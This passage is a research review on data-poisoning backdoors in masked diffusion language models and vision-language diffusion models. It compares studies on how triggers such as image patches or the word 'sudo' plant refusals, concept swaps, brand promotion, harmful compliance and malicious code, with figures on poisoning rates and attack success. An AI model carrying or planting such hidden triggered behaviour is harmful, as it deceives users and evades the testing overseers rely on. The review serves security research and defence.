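# Data-poisoning backdoors in diffusion language models and vision-language diffusion models

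## How masked diffusion language models work and what a poisoning backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. An attacker plants it during training, often by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. On any other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers began studying backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and later studied them in chatbots. In 2026 they turned to diffusion language models, a newer kind of text generator that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, whereas an ordinary chatbot writes from left to right.

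Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, planted a backdoor in LLaDA-V, a diffusion language model that answers questions about pictures. They pasted a 20-by-20-pixel black square into the corner of some training photos and paired those photos with refusals. After training, the model refused to answer on 98.5 percent of the test photos that had the square and never gave the planted refusal on photos without it, so someone trying it on ordinary photos would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. It also scored 48.4 on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images from many school and university subjects, against 49.1 for the same model tuned on clean data.

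### Learning by filling in blanks

Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion language model is instead trained to restore randomly hidden parts of a text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scaled this approach to 8 billion parameters in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained their model, LLaDA, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found that it performed roughly as well as Meta's LLaMA3 8B. Masked diffusion language models now range from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, according to *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

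For each training example, the procedure draws a mask ratio *t* uniformly between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a special mask symbol with probability *t*, independently of the others. Researchers call this the forward process, a term from image generation, where training adds more and more noise to a picture. Older masked language models such as BERT hid a fixed share of the text. LLaDA trains on every ratio, so it can generate text starting from a fully masked sequence.

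During pretraining, any token can be masked. During fine-tuning, the model learns to follow instructions from pairs of prompts and responses, and only the response is masked. A backdoor trigger in the prompt is therefore visible in every training pass, while the attacker's target response is masked in different places each time.

The training loss adds up the network's errors on the masked tokens:

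$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid u, x_t\right)\right]$$

Here *u* is the prompt, $x_t$ is the partly masked response, *M* is the set of masked positions, and $p_\theta(x^i \mid u, x_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true token at position *i*. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples, mask ratios and random maskings. Only masked tokens add to the loss. Each adds the negative logarithm of its probability (the cross-entropy), which is near zero when the network is confident and right.

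A response of *L* tokens has *tL* masks on average, so the sum in the loss has few terms when *t* is small. The factor 1/*t* compensates for this, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. Some implementations use a slightly different weight. *BadDLM* (Zhai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides by the number of tokens actually masked, which is nearly equivalent apart from a constant factor for the length of the response.

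### Five tokens, two passes

Take the response "The answer is dog." to a question about a photo, an example from Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025), in *LaViDa*. It has five tokens, counting the full stop. Suppose the draw gives a mask ratio of 0.4, and the masks, written here as ■, land on two of them:

> The ■ ■ dog .

The network receives the prompt and this partly masked sentence. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "answer" at the first masked position and 0.8 to "is" at the second. The loss for the pass is then (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8) / 0.4, or about 2.29. The word "dog" adds nothing to the loss because it was not masked. Since "dog" is the only word in the sentence that depends on the photo, the model learns almost nothing about using the photo from this pass.

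In another pass the ratio comes out at 0.6 and the masks fall on the other three tokens:

> ■ answer is ■ ■

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "The", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.95 to the full stop. The loss is about 2.27, and almost nine tenths of it comes from "dog". Since all mask ratios are equally likely, each token is masked in about half of all passes.

Autoregressive training puts the same sentence through a simpler loss:

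$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid u, x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}\right)$$

In autoregressive training, every token contributes to the loss in every pass, always with the same context. The network predicts "dog" only from the prompt and "The answer is". In masked diffusion, each of the other four tokens can be visible or hidden, so "dog" has sixteen possible contexts, ranging from the prompt alone to the prompt and the rest of the sentence. Masked diffusion masks each token with probability *t* and multiplies the loss on masked tokens by 1/*t*, so a token's average weight is one, as in autoregressive training. However, the training signal for a given token arrives less regularly, and its context varies more.

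An attacker needs the model to learn the word that carries the planted behaviour. In another backdoor that Wan and colleagues tested, the model describes a dog as a boat when the black square is present, so a poisoned response might read "The answer is boat." Only the training passes that mask "boat" push the model to connect the square with that word, because the other passes train it on just the harmless words around it.

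### Generating an answer

To generate a response, the operator sets its length and fills it with masks. The network predicts all the masked tokens at once. The decoder, the routine that turns predictions into text, keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain. In a step from mask ratio *t* down to a lower ratio *s*, the decoder remasks a fraction *s/t* of the tokens it has just predicted. In theory, the tokens to remask should be chosen at random, but Nie and colleagues got better results by keeping the predictions with the highest confidence, and LLaDA-V mostly uses the same rule.

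With five positions and mask ratios of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, a model could generate "The answer is dog." in three steps. In the first step, the network predicts all five tokens, and the decoder keeps the two most confident predictions, "The" and the full stop. In the second step, the network uses those two tokens to predict the other three again, and the decoder keeps "answer" and "is". The third step fills the last position with "dog". In another run, the decoder might keep "dog" first if the photo clearly showed a dog. Kept tokens don't change, and all later predictions depend on them, so a trigger that shifts the first step towards the attacker's text affects every step after it.

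The number of steps is adjustable. LaViDa, a model much like LLaDA-V, fills one token per step by default. With half as many steps, it fills two per step on average, which is faster but usually produces somewhat worse output. LLaDA can also split a long response into blocks and complete them from left to right, running the masking procedure inside each block. Wan and colleagues gave LLaDA-V 32 positions and 32 steps in their attack tests.

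### How the picture reaches the language model

LLaDA-V and LaViDa are vision-language diffusion models, which are masked diffusion language models that also take an image as input and answer in text. Both follow a design that autoregressive models had made standard. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the image into a set of vectors. A small network called the projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, as input together with the question.

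*LLaDA-V* (You, Nie and colleagues, 2025) combines the SigLIP 2 encoder and a two-layer projector with LLaDA 8B. Li and colleagues built LaViDa from an earlier SigLIP encoder and either LLaDA 8B or Dream 7B, another masked diffusion language model. LaViDa resizes the picture to 768 by 768 pixels, cuts it into four tiles, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. The encoder produces 729 vectors for each of these five views, or 3,645 in total. LaViDa then reduces them to 980 by averaging over small neighbourhoods. A black square in a photo can influence the answer only through these 980 vectors.

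Training on images is called visual instruction tuning. Each example contains an image, a prompt and a written response, such as a photo, a question about it and a good answer. For LLaDA-V, You et al. first trained only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, so that the visual tokens would line up with the model's representation of words. They then trained all three parts on 10 million single-image examples, followed by about 2 million more with single images, several images or video, and finally on data that requires step-by-step reasoning. LaViDa used the same first stage and a smaller second stage with a million examples. In both models, the image and the prompt stay unmasked throughout, and the loss is the one given above with the image added to the prompt.

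Li and colleagues made one change to address the problem in the dog example, because answers to questions about images are often a word or two long. They create two masked versions of every example with opposite masks, so that each token is hidden in exactly one of them, as in the two passes worked through above. They call this complementary masking, and it ensures that the decisive word enters the loss every time the example is used.

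Masked diffusion models are competitive with autoregressive ones. LLaDA-V did better on 11 of 18 tasks than LLaMA3-V, which the same researchers built with an autoregressive language model and otherwise the same components.

### The terms of an attack

The black square is the *trigger*, the pattern in the input that activates the backdoor. A text trigger can be a single word, but *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) also lists sentence structures and letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets. The *target* is the output or behaviour that the attacker wants when the trigger is present, here a refusal. To make a poisoned example for LLaDA-V, the attacker takes an ordinary training triple, adds the trigger to the image and replaces the real response with their own, leaving the prompt unchanged.

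The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's response. Wan and colleagues set it at 20 percent for the refusal attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, judged by a stated criterion such as the presence of a fixed phrase. In their test, the model refused on 197 of 200 triggered images, a rate of 98.5 percent. The *false activation rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and it was zero on another 200 images. The *clean score* is the model's performance on a benchmark without triggers, here MMMU. An attacker cares about all of these measures because a model that refuses at random or performs noticeably worse will not stay in use for long.

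### Who the attacker is

The research on diffusion language models assumes two quite different attackers, and some of the apparent conflict between papers comes from this.

One kind of attacker can only supply data. Wan and colleagues let this attacker change the training set at will, but training must use the usual method and loss. The attacker might publish a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to use it, or upload it to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data. In both cases, the victim runs the training. This is *ordinary data poisoning*.

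The other attacker runs the training and releases the resulting model. Zhai and colleagues describe someone who takes a public diffusion language model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it, and releases it as a helpful model for a specialized field. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a similar attacker and a victim who checks only the quality of normal output before adopting the model. People have good reason to download models, since few can afford the 130,000 H800 GPU-hours that pretraining LLaDA took. But as Wang and colleagues point out, good results on clean inputs do not rule out a backdoor.

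Whoever controls the training run can do everything a data supplier can, and can also change the loss, edit the weights, or alter how poisoned examples are masked. An attack that alters the masking is an *altered-masking attack*. If one succeeds, it shows a threat only from whoever trains and releases the model, whereas successful ordinary data poisoning shows a threat from data suppliers too. Xu and Parhi call backdoors a special type of data poisoning, but that description is too narrow when the attacker can also change the training procedure.

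### From stop signs to text

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the threat with image classifiers. They added stickers to pictures of stop signs, labelled the pictures as speed limits and mixed them into the training data. The resulting classifiers misclassified more than 90 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their attacker controlled the training but relied mainly on poisoned data, although in some experiments with handwritten digits they also had to adjust training settings to make the attack work. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, attacked models that generate images, using a method called BadDiffusion. Their model generated faces from random noise, but when the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses it generated one particular cat. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction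 Tuning*, poisoned the instruction data of language models. As few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the models give consistently negative or garbled output on many tasks whenever a chosen phrase, such as "Joe Biden", appeared.

BadDiffusion looks like the natural model for an attack on diffusion language models, but it depends on a property of images that text lacks. Pixels are numbers, and image diffusion adds random Gaussian noise to them. After *t* steps a clean training image $x_0$ has become noise scattered around $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$, a fading copy of itself, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero. At the end only noise around zero remains. For poisoned examples Chou and colleagues shifted the centre of the noise to

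$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0' + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r$$

where $x_0'$ is the attacker's target picture and *r* is an image with the trigger in it. As the target fades out the trigger fades in, and the process ends in noise centred on the trigger image. The network learns to run this backwards, from noise with a trigger to the cat.

In the standard masking process, a token is either itself or a mask, so an attacker cannot add 30 percent of a trigger to a word, and there is no average to shift. Random noise can contain a faint trigger, such as a pair of glasses, but at the end of the masking process every response, poisoned or clean, is the same row of masks, with no room for a trigger. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that neither attacks built for Gaussian noise nor those built for left-to-right prediction apply directly to masked diffusion.

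An attack that manipulates next-token prediction inside the training code has to be rebuilt for masked diffusion models, but poisoned data can be used unchanged, because a prompt containing the trigger and a response containing the target can be masked like any other training example. Experiments in 2026 disagreed on whether the model then reliably learns to associate the trigger with the target. Wan et al. found that it does in models that take images, while Zhai et al. and Cao et al. found ordinary poisoning unreliable in models that take only text.

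## The case that ordinary data poisoning is enough: vision-language models

The best evidence that an attacker needs only poisoned data comes from Wan and colleagues. They applied a poisoning method designed for autoregressive models to LLaDA-V and LaViDa without changing the training procedure. In both models, each of the three behaviours they planted appeared on at least 90 percent of triggered images.

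### The poisoned training set

The training set joins *N* clean triples of image *v*, prompt *p* and response *x* with *K* poisoned ones:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} = \{(v_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N} \;\cup\; \{(v_j^{\text{trig}},\,p_j,\,x_j^{\text{adv}})\}_{j=1}^{K}$$

Training minimises the average loss over this set. With a poisoning rate of *r* = *K*/(*N* + *K*), the average splits into two parts:

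$$\mathcal{L} = (1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$$

Both parts are the usual masked diffusion loss. A model that can detect the trigger can make both small by giving the attacker's response when the trigger is present and the ordinary response when it isn't. The loss for an autoregressive model splits the same way, with the next-token loss in each part. However, the formula only guarantees that a backdoored model would have a low loss. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such a model with limited data and time.

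Wan and colleagues further fine-tuned the public models. For two of the three behaviours, they drew 1,000 examples from CC-SBU-Align, an image-text dataset used to instruction-tune MiniGPT-4, an earlier vision-language model. At their default poisoning rate of 20 percent, about 200 of these carried the trigger. For the third behaviour, calling a dog a boat, they used 500 dog photos from Flickr8k, a captioned photo dataset. To save computing power, they trained only the projector and froze the vision encoder and the language model, so all the fine-tuning ran on eight GPUs with 24 GB of memory each.

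Wan and colleagues also made the attacker's job easier by replacing the dataset's original responses with text generated by LLaDA-V, so that the training data would match the style of a diffusion model. LLaDA-V then had little to learn from the clean examples, so it probably learned mainly the planted behaviour. An attacker who publishes a complete dataset could do the same, because LLaDA-V is public, but one who adds a few hundred examples to somebody else's dataset could not rewrite the rest. Wan and colleagues report no run with the original responses, so it is hard to say how much replacing them helped.

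They also trained for many epochs, or complete passes through the data. The refusal and insertion attacks ran for 20 epochs, and the dog attack ran for 40 on LLaDA-V and 10 on LaViDa. Over 20 epochs, 200 poisoned examples come up 4,000 times, with fresh random masks each time. A word that recurs in every planted response would enter the loss about half of those times, or roughly 2,000. After that much repetition, it matters little that the training signal for a single example is irregular. But the victim chooses the number of epochs, not the data supplier, and may well stop much sooner. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on autoregressive vision-language models, used two epochs.

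### Three planted behaviours

Besides the refusal and dog attacks, Wan and colleagues tested an insertion attack, which makes the model begin its response with a fixed tag containing the word "backdoor".

The model can refuse without using the picture. The dog attack requires more precision because the model has to replace one concept and produce a sensible description, even though most of the visual tokens still show a dog.

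| Model | Planted behaviour | Attack success rate | False activation rate | MMMU, backdoored | MMMU, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refusal | 98.5% | 0.0% | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| LLaDA-V | Inserted tag | 92.5% | 0.0% | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| LLaDA-V | Dog becomes boat | 94.5% | 1.5% | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| LaViDa | Refusal | 93.5% | 2.5% | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| LaViDa | Inserted tag | 93.5% | 2.5% | 41.9 | 43.6 |
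| LaViDa | Dog becomes boat | 90.0% | 2.0% | 41.3 | 43.6 |

Every rate comes from 200 held-out images. The clean models, which Wan and colleagues fine-tuned on unpoisoned data, never showed any of the three behaviours, even on images with the square, so the poisoned examples must be responsible, not the square alone.

The backdoors in LaViDa were less well hidden than those in LLaDA-V. LaViDa lost 1.7 to 2.2 points on MMMU in each of the three attacks, and it refused on 5 of the 200 pictures without a square. A user who sent it a few dozen ordinary photos would have a fair chance of getting an unexplained refusal. On LLaDA-V, only the dog attack did comparable damage.

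Wan and colleagues also placed the square differently for the two models, in the top left corner for LLaDA-V and in the centre for LaViDa, and they give no reason. LaViDa's four tiles meet in the centre of the picture, so a square placed there touches all four, while a square in a corner touches only one. If the placement made the trigger easier to learn, an attacker would need to know something about how the victim's model handles images.

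The study by Wan and colleagues makes the strongest case for ordinary poisoning, but even there the method was not equally reliable in every case. LaViDa's dog attack was the hardest to plant. Low poisoning rates did not plant it reliably, so they raised the rate to 40 percent for that case. They don't report the success rates at lower levels. LaViDa also had only 10 epochs of this training, compared with 40 for LLaDA-V, so it isn't clear whether LaViDa is more resistant or was just trained less.

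It is also unclear what the dog attack taught the models. All the photos in its poisoning pool showed dogs, so a model could do well on the test by learning that the square means "boat", without learning anything about dogs in particular. One way to check would be to put the square on pictures of cats or bicycles and see whether the models describe those as boats too. The difference matters to an attacker because a backdoor that affects every picture is easier to discover by accident than one that affects only dogs.

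LaViDa's decoding settings were slightly more demanding than LLaDA-V's because it filled two positions per step on average instead of one. The backdoor still worked at this faster setting.

### Other triggers, more poison and more benchmarks

Wan and colleagues repeated the insertion attack on LLaDA-V with three other triggers to check whether it depended on an easily visible black square. The success rate was 98.5 percent with a patch of random noise, which stands out less than a black one, 95.0 percent with patches in all four corners, and 93.0 percent with a second picture blended faintly into the whole photo. All three did at least as well as the single black square, which had a success rate of 92.5 percent. The false activation rate stayed at zero except with the blended picture, where it was 0.5 percent. MMMU scores ranged from 47.4 with the noise patch to 48.7 with the four corners,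 a little below the clean model's 49.1.

The blended picture is the most informative of these because it changes the whole image slightly instead of replacing one small part, as the black square does. Since both work, the attack doesn't seem to rely on one conspicuous visual token that the projector can single out.

They also varied the poisoning rate for the insertion attack on LLaDA-V, testing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The success rate generally rose with the share of poisoned examples. They did not test rates below 10 percent, where most of the work on autoregressive models has been done and where an attacker who contributes to a large dataset would have to operate.

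MMMU alone might miss damage to other abilities, so Wan and colleagues tested the LLaDA-V models on five more benchmarks. These were MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU; MMStar and MMBench, which test a broad mix of knowledge and reasoning; AI2D, which has questions about diagrams; and RealWorldQA, which uses photos of everyday scenes. Across all six benchmarks, the clean model averaged 60.6, and the backdoored models averaged 60.6 for insertion, 60.4 for refusal and 59.9 for the dog attack.

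Those averages combine losses and gains. All three backdoored models lost between 1.1 and 1.7 points on MMStar and gained between 0.7 and 1.1 on MMMU-Pro. Changes this small would not alarm anyone deciding whether to use the model. The wider set of tests did not include LaViDa, which had the more consistent losses on MMMU.

### Where a projector-only backdoor is stored

Because the encoder and the language model were frozen, a clean LLaDA-V and a backdoored one differ only in the projector. The square changes some of the encoder's output vectors, as any change to the picture would. The retrained projector turns the changed vectors into unusual visual tokens, and the unchanged language model responds to those tokens with a refusal. The tokens work rather like a hidden instruction to refuse, made of vectors instead of words. When Wan and colleagues masked the visual tokens that most influenced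 the model's first prediction, the planted behaviour largely disappeared. They later used this observation in their defence, DiSP.

*ProjLens* (2026) examined this kind of backdoor in more detail in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied autoregressive vision-language model. The researchers poisoned about 10 percent of the fine-tuning data and trained only the model's projector. They planted four behaviours, with success rates between 82.0 and 98.3 percent, and then compared the projector's weights with those of a clean one.

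The researchers found no "trigger neurons", meaning units in the projector that respond only when the trigger is present. The weight changes were spread widely and looked unremarkable, but only a small part of them mattered for the backdoor. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple components ordered by size. Subtracting just the largest component of the change in the projector's second layer raised the refusal model's accuracy on the poisoned task from 6.0 to 65.6 percent. When they added the three largest components of each layer's change to a clean projector, it refused on 75.4 percent of triggered images.

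Fine-tuning had also pushed the visual tokens of all images, with or without the trigger, in nearly the same direction. For the refusal attack, the researchers translated this direction into the language model's vocabulary and got tokens such as "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted refusal. How far each visual token moved correlated with the length of the encoder's vector at above 0.95. The researchers suggest that the trigger changes the lengths of some vectors, which alters how far those tokens move and makes the model refuse. That last step is still a hypothesis, but the common direction explains how a small change in the projector can steer an unchanged language model.

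Tokens from clean images also move towards the refusal, so the backdoored model came closer to refusing these images even though it still answered them normally. Its average per-token probability for the planted refusal on clean images rose from 13 to 51 percent. In testing, a false activation rate of zero, such as LLaDA-V's for refusals, could therefore hide a similar shift.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence about the language model's side of the process. It measured attention, which is how a language model weighs the different parts of its input. In backdoored autoregressive models, visual tokens that carry the trigger drew attention away from the text of the prompt. That would help explain why the model stops following the user's question.

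None of this work has been repeated on a diffusion model. LLaDA-V has the same kind of two-layer projector as LLaVA-1.5, so a similar mechanism is plausible. Whatever the mechanism, LLaDA-V's language model was frozen during the attack, so the experiments show only that the masked diffusion loss can train a projector to exploit a diffusion language model. They leave open whether the language model itself would learn to connect a trigger with a target when trained on poisoned examples. A text-only model such as LLaDA has no projector, so an attack has to change the language model's own weights or the vectors it uses for words. Ordinary poisoning could therefore succeed on LLaDA-V and fail on LLaDA.

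Evidence from autoregressive models suggests that other parts of the model can learn a backdoor as well as the projector can. *BackdoorVLM* attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with a noise patch as the trigger and 5 percent poison, and varied which parts of the model were trained. The success rate for refusals was 99.8 percent when only the vision encoder was trained, 99.6 percent when only the language model was trained, and 99.3 percent when the language model and projector were trained together. If diffusion models behave the same way, poisoned images would also work against a victim who fine-tunes all of LLaDA-V. Wan and colleagues did not test this, and it is the most useful experiment missing from their study.

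### How the autoregressive results compare

Wan and colleagues took the projector-only design and the idea of a noise patch from TrojVLM, a 2024 attack on autoregressive vision-language models. TrojVLM is not a pure data-poisoning attack. *BackdoorVLM* classes it among attacks that interfere with training because it uses a specially designed loss. The same is true of its successor, VLOOD. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), VLOOD's attacker has no access to the data for the victim's task and instead uses 3,000 image-text pairs of a different kind. Wan and colleagues kept the standard loss, so in that respect their attacker has less power than TrojVLM's.

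VL-Trojan, another well-known attack, relies on data alone. Its trigger has two parts, an image patch that the attacker optimises and a short string in the prompt. It is a poor match for Wan and colleagues' attack because its success depends mostly on the string. When *BackdoorVLM* tested VL-Trojan's refusal attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1 percent poison, the attack succeeded every time with the string alone and never with the patch alone.

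The nearest equivalent to the dog attack is in *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which ran TrojVLM and VL-Trojan on four autoregressive models with a target that turned people into dogs. Success rates on captions and questions were between 88 and 95 percent, a range that includes LLaDA-V's 94.5 percent and LaViDa's 90.0 percent. *CBV* used a default poisoning rate of 5 percent and counted a success whenever the target word appeared in the output. *BackdoorVLM* tried to turn cars into bananas, using an image patch and 5 percent poison, and succeeded only 64.8 percent of the time when the language model and the projector were trained, compared with 99.3 percent for refusals. Swapping one concept for another seems to be harder than forcing a fixed response in both autoregressive and diffusion models, which fits the difficulty with LaViDa.

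Guo and colleagues also tested an attack that changes only the images in the training data. Every poisoned example still has a correct caption, so a person reading through the data would find nothing wrong. Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples are much easier to spot, since a photo of a dog with a caption about a boat is an obvious error. In the captioning tests, the image-only attack succeeded on 84 to 88 percent of triggered images.

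The closest-matched comparison is for fixed text, where the model must produce a set phrase. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran several standard attacks as baselines for a new one. Like Wan and colleagues, they trained only the projector and used an image patch. They trained on 6,000 images, 5 percent of which were poisoned.

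| Study | Model | Parts trained | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | LLaDA-V | Projector | 20% | Black patch, fixed position | 92.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Projector | 5% | Patch | 100% |
| *ProjLens* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Projector | 10% | Green patch, fixed position | 98.3% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model and projector | 5% | Noise patch, random position | 95.5% |
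| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model and projector | 1% | Noise patch, random position | 0% |

The experiments in the first three rows trained the same parts of the model and used similar triggers and targets. They differed in the data, the amount of poison and probably the length of training. On these figures, LLaDA-V is about as easy to backdoor as LLaVA-1.5, or perhaps slightly harder. A proper test would train LLaDA-V and its autoregressive counterpart, LLaMA3-V, on the same poisoned images, but no one has published that experiment.

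Ordinary poisoning with image triggers can also fail in autoregressive models. At 1 percent poison, the noise patch in *BackdoorVLM* had no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B (last row), while a blended picture reached 93.5 percent on the same task. On another autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the blended picture reached only 29.9 percent. In *ProjLens*, shrinking a green patch to 7 by 7 pixels cut the success rate for refusals to 1.5 percent, even with 10 percent poison, and a faint patch of noise reached 7.7 percent. A failure or success with one model and one trigger is therefore weak evidence about a whole class of models. Wan and colleagues tested two diffusion models and five arrangements of the trigger, but only at high poisoning rates, and they reported a single figure for each setting.

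As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have repeated their attack on a vision-language diffusion model. The most recent follow-up on backdoors in masked diffusion models, by Wang and colleagues in November, uses rare words in text prompts as triggers, so it doesn't test that attack.

The split between images and text is surprising because text triggers are easier to plant than image triggers in autoregressive models. At 1 percent poison, *BackdoorVLM* reports a 100 percent success rate for refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a single trigger word in the prompt, and zero with an image patch. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that image backdoors are considerably harder to plant because the vision encoder is large and usually frozen, and because a visual trigger has to survive changes such as cropping. Projector-only attacks work without changing the encoder, which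 weakens the first reason, but the overall pattern in *BackdoorVLM* supports the conclusion that image backdoors are harder. That pattern suggests ordinary poisoning should work better on text-only diffusion models than on LLaDA-V, but researchers who tried it on text models reported the opposite.

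## The case that ordinary data poisoning is unreliable: text models

The evidence that ordinary poisoning is unreliable comes from two papers published in May 2026, one by Zhai and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues. Each team built an altered-masking attack and used ordinary poisoning as a baseline. These baselines are the best evidence on text models, although neither team reports trying to make them as effective as possible. Zhai and colleagues' baseline produced the planted behaviour on roughly half of the triggered prompts. The success rate of Cao and colleagues' baseline ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the amount of poison, the target and the kind of training.

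### Success on about half of the prompts

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following models LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-Instruct-7B with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each training set had 4,000 examples, 400 of them poisoned, and the trigger was the word "sudo". Wan and colleagues had trained only LLaDA-V's projector, so this experiment tested whether the language model itself can learn a backdoor.

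The experiments tested four planted behaviours. The first makes the model mention Nike when it gives shopping advice. The second makes it hostile and dismissive about whatever topic the user raises. The third makes it comply with harmful requests, and the fourth adds a malicious command to the code it writes. For the brand name and the code, a response counted as a success if it contained the expected text. GPT-5 graded responses for the other two. To count as a success, a harmful answer had to score at least 4 on a five-point scale, and a hostile one had to score −2 or lower on a scale from −3 to +3.

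The 500 test prompts for each behaviour came from different sources than the training data. For instance, the model learned the hostile tone from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, but was tested on topics from Wikipedia. This is harder than responding to new examples from Alpaca.

| Model | Training | Brand name | Hostile tone | Harmful compliance | Malicious code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
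| LLaDA | No poisoning | 2.7% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 65.5 |
| LLaDA | Plain fine-tuning | 38.5% | 42.4% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| LLaDA | Virtual prompt injection | 41.2% | 49.2% | – | 39.8% | 65.5 |
| LLaDA | Preference training | 72.8% | 69.8% | 65.2% | 76.4% | 64.1–64.6 |
| Dream | No poisoning | 5.8% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 67.2 |
| Dream | Plain fine-tuning | 45.1% | 48.9% | 52.4% | 53.8% | 67.0–67.1 |
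| Dream | Virtual prompt injection | 48.8% | 54.1% | – | 47.4% | 67.0–67.1 |
| Dream | Preference training | 69.6% | 67.5% | 63.8% | 70.9% | 65.9–66.3 |

The clean score here comes from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Plain fine-tuning on the poisoned data barely changed this score. The attack success rates are far above those of the unpoisoned models, so both models learned something from the 400 examples. But the rates are well below the 90 percent or more that Wan and colleagues reported for vision-language models.

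Virtual prompt injection is a poisoning method designed for autoregressive models. The attacker has a model write responses under a hidden instruction, such as one to praise a certain brand, and then trains on those responses with the instruction removed. The method did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on the brand name and the hostile tone, and worse on the code. The table has no figures for harmful compliance because safeguards in current models stopped Zhai and colleagues from generating the poisoned responses.

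The preference-training baseline used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other. Each pair here had a poisoned response and a normal one. This worked considerably better, with success rates between 63.8 and 76.4 percent. It lowered MMLU by 0.9 to 1.4 points, with larger drops at higher poisoning rates. A user choosing a model would probably not notice a one-point difference, though Zhai and colleagues treat the decline as significant.

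Preference training counts as ordinary data poisoning only if the victim was going to use it anyway. Still, Zhai and colleagues do not mention changing the masking for this baseline. If they did not change it, standard masking alone does not limit an attack to a success rate of about 50 percent.

### How far the 50 percent can be trusted

Plain fine-tuning might have done better with more training. Five epochs over 4,000 examples in batches of 32 come to only 625 updates, and each of the 400 poisoned examples appeared only five times. The learning rate was a fifth of the one Cao and colleagues used to tune LLaDA-8B-Instruct with LoRA for their own attack. Zhai and colleagues do not report training the baseline for longer or at a higher learning rate. They did vary the poisoning rate from 1 to 20 percent and found that success rose with it for every method.

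By contrast, the paper's altered-masking attack succeeded on more than 90 percent of prompts under the same settings. This supports the paper's claim that ordinary poisoning is weaker for a given amount of training, but it doesn't show how well ordinary poisoning would work against a victim who trains for longer.

The figures for harmful compliance are the hardest to interpret. For this target, Zhai and colleagues describe poisoned examples made from ordinary Alpaca instructions, with the answers rewritten into a step-by-step format. These examples contain no harmful content, so the attack relies on the model carrying that format over to harmful requests. An attacker who supplies data could write harmful answers instead, which might work better.

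Some of that compliance may also be unrelated to the trigger. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned models complied without it. When Wang and colleagues tested the altered-masking version of this backdoor in LLaDA, the model complied with 18 of 100 harmful prompts that had no trigger. They attribute this to the model's own tendency to comply, not to the backdoor. But the unpoisoned LLaDA complied only 1.2 percent of the time in Zhai and colleagues' test, which used a different judge. The fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the model's refusals in general. If fine-tuning without the altered masking did the same, the trigger accounts for less than the full 48.4 percent.

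Results may also vary substantially from run to run. The altered-masking attack has an adjustable strength, and at zero it is equivalent to plain fine-tuning. At a strength of 0.5, harmful compliance was 28.4 percent, 20 points below the plain fine-tuning baseline, although it rose steadily as the strength increased to 1.8. Either the baseline differed in some other respect, or two similar runs can end up 20 points apart. Either way, gaps of five or ten points in the table, such as those between plain fine-tuning and virtual prompt injection, mean little.

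### Thirty-two runs on a small model

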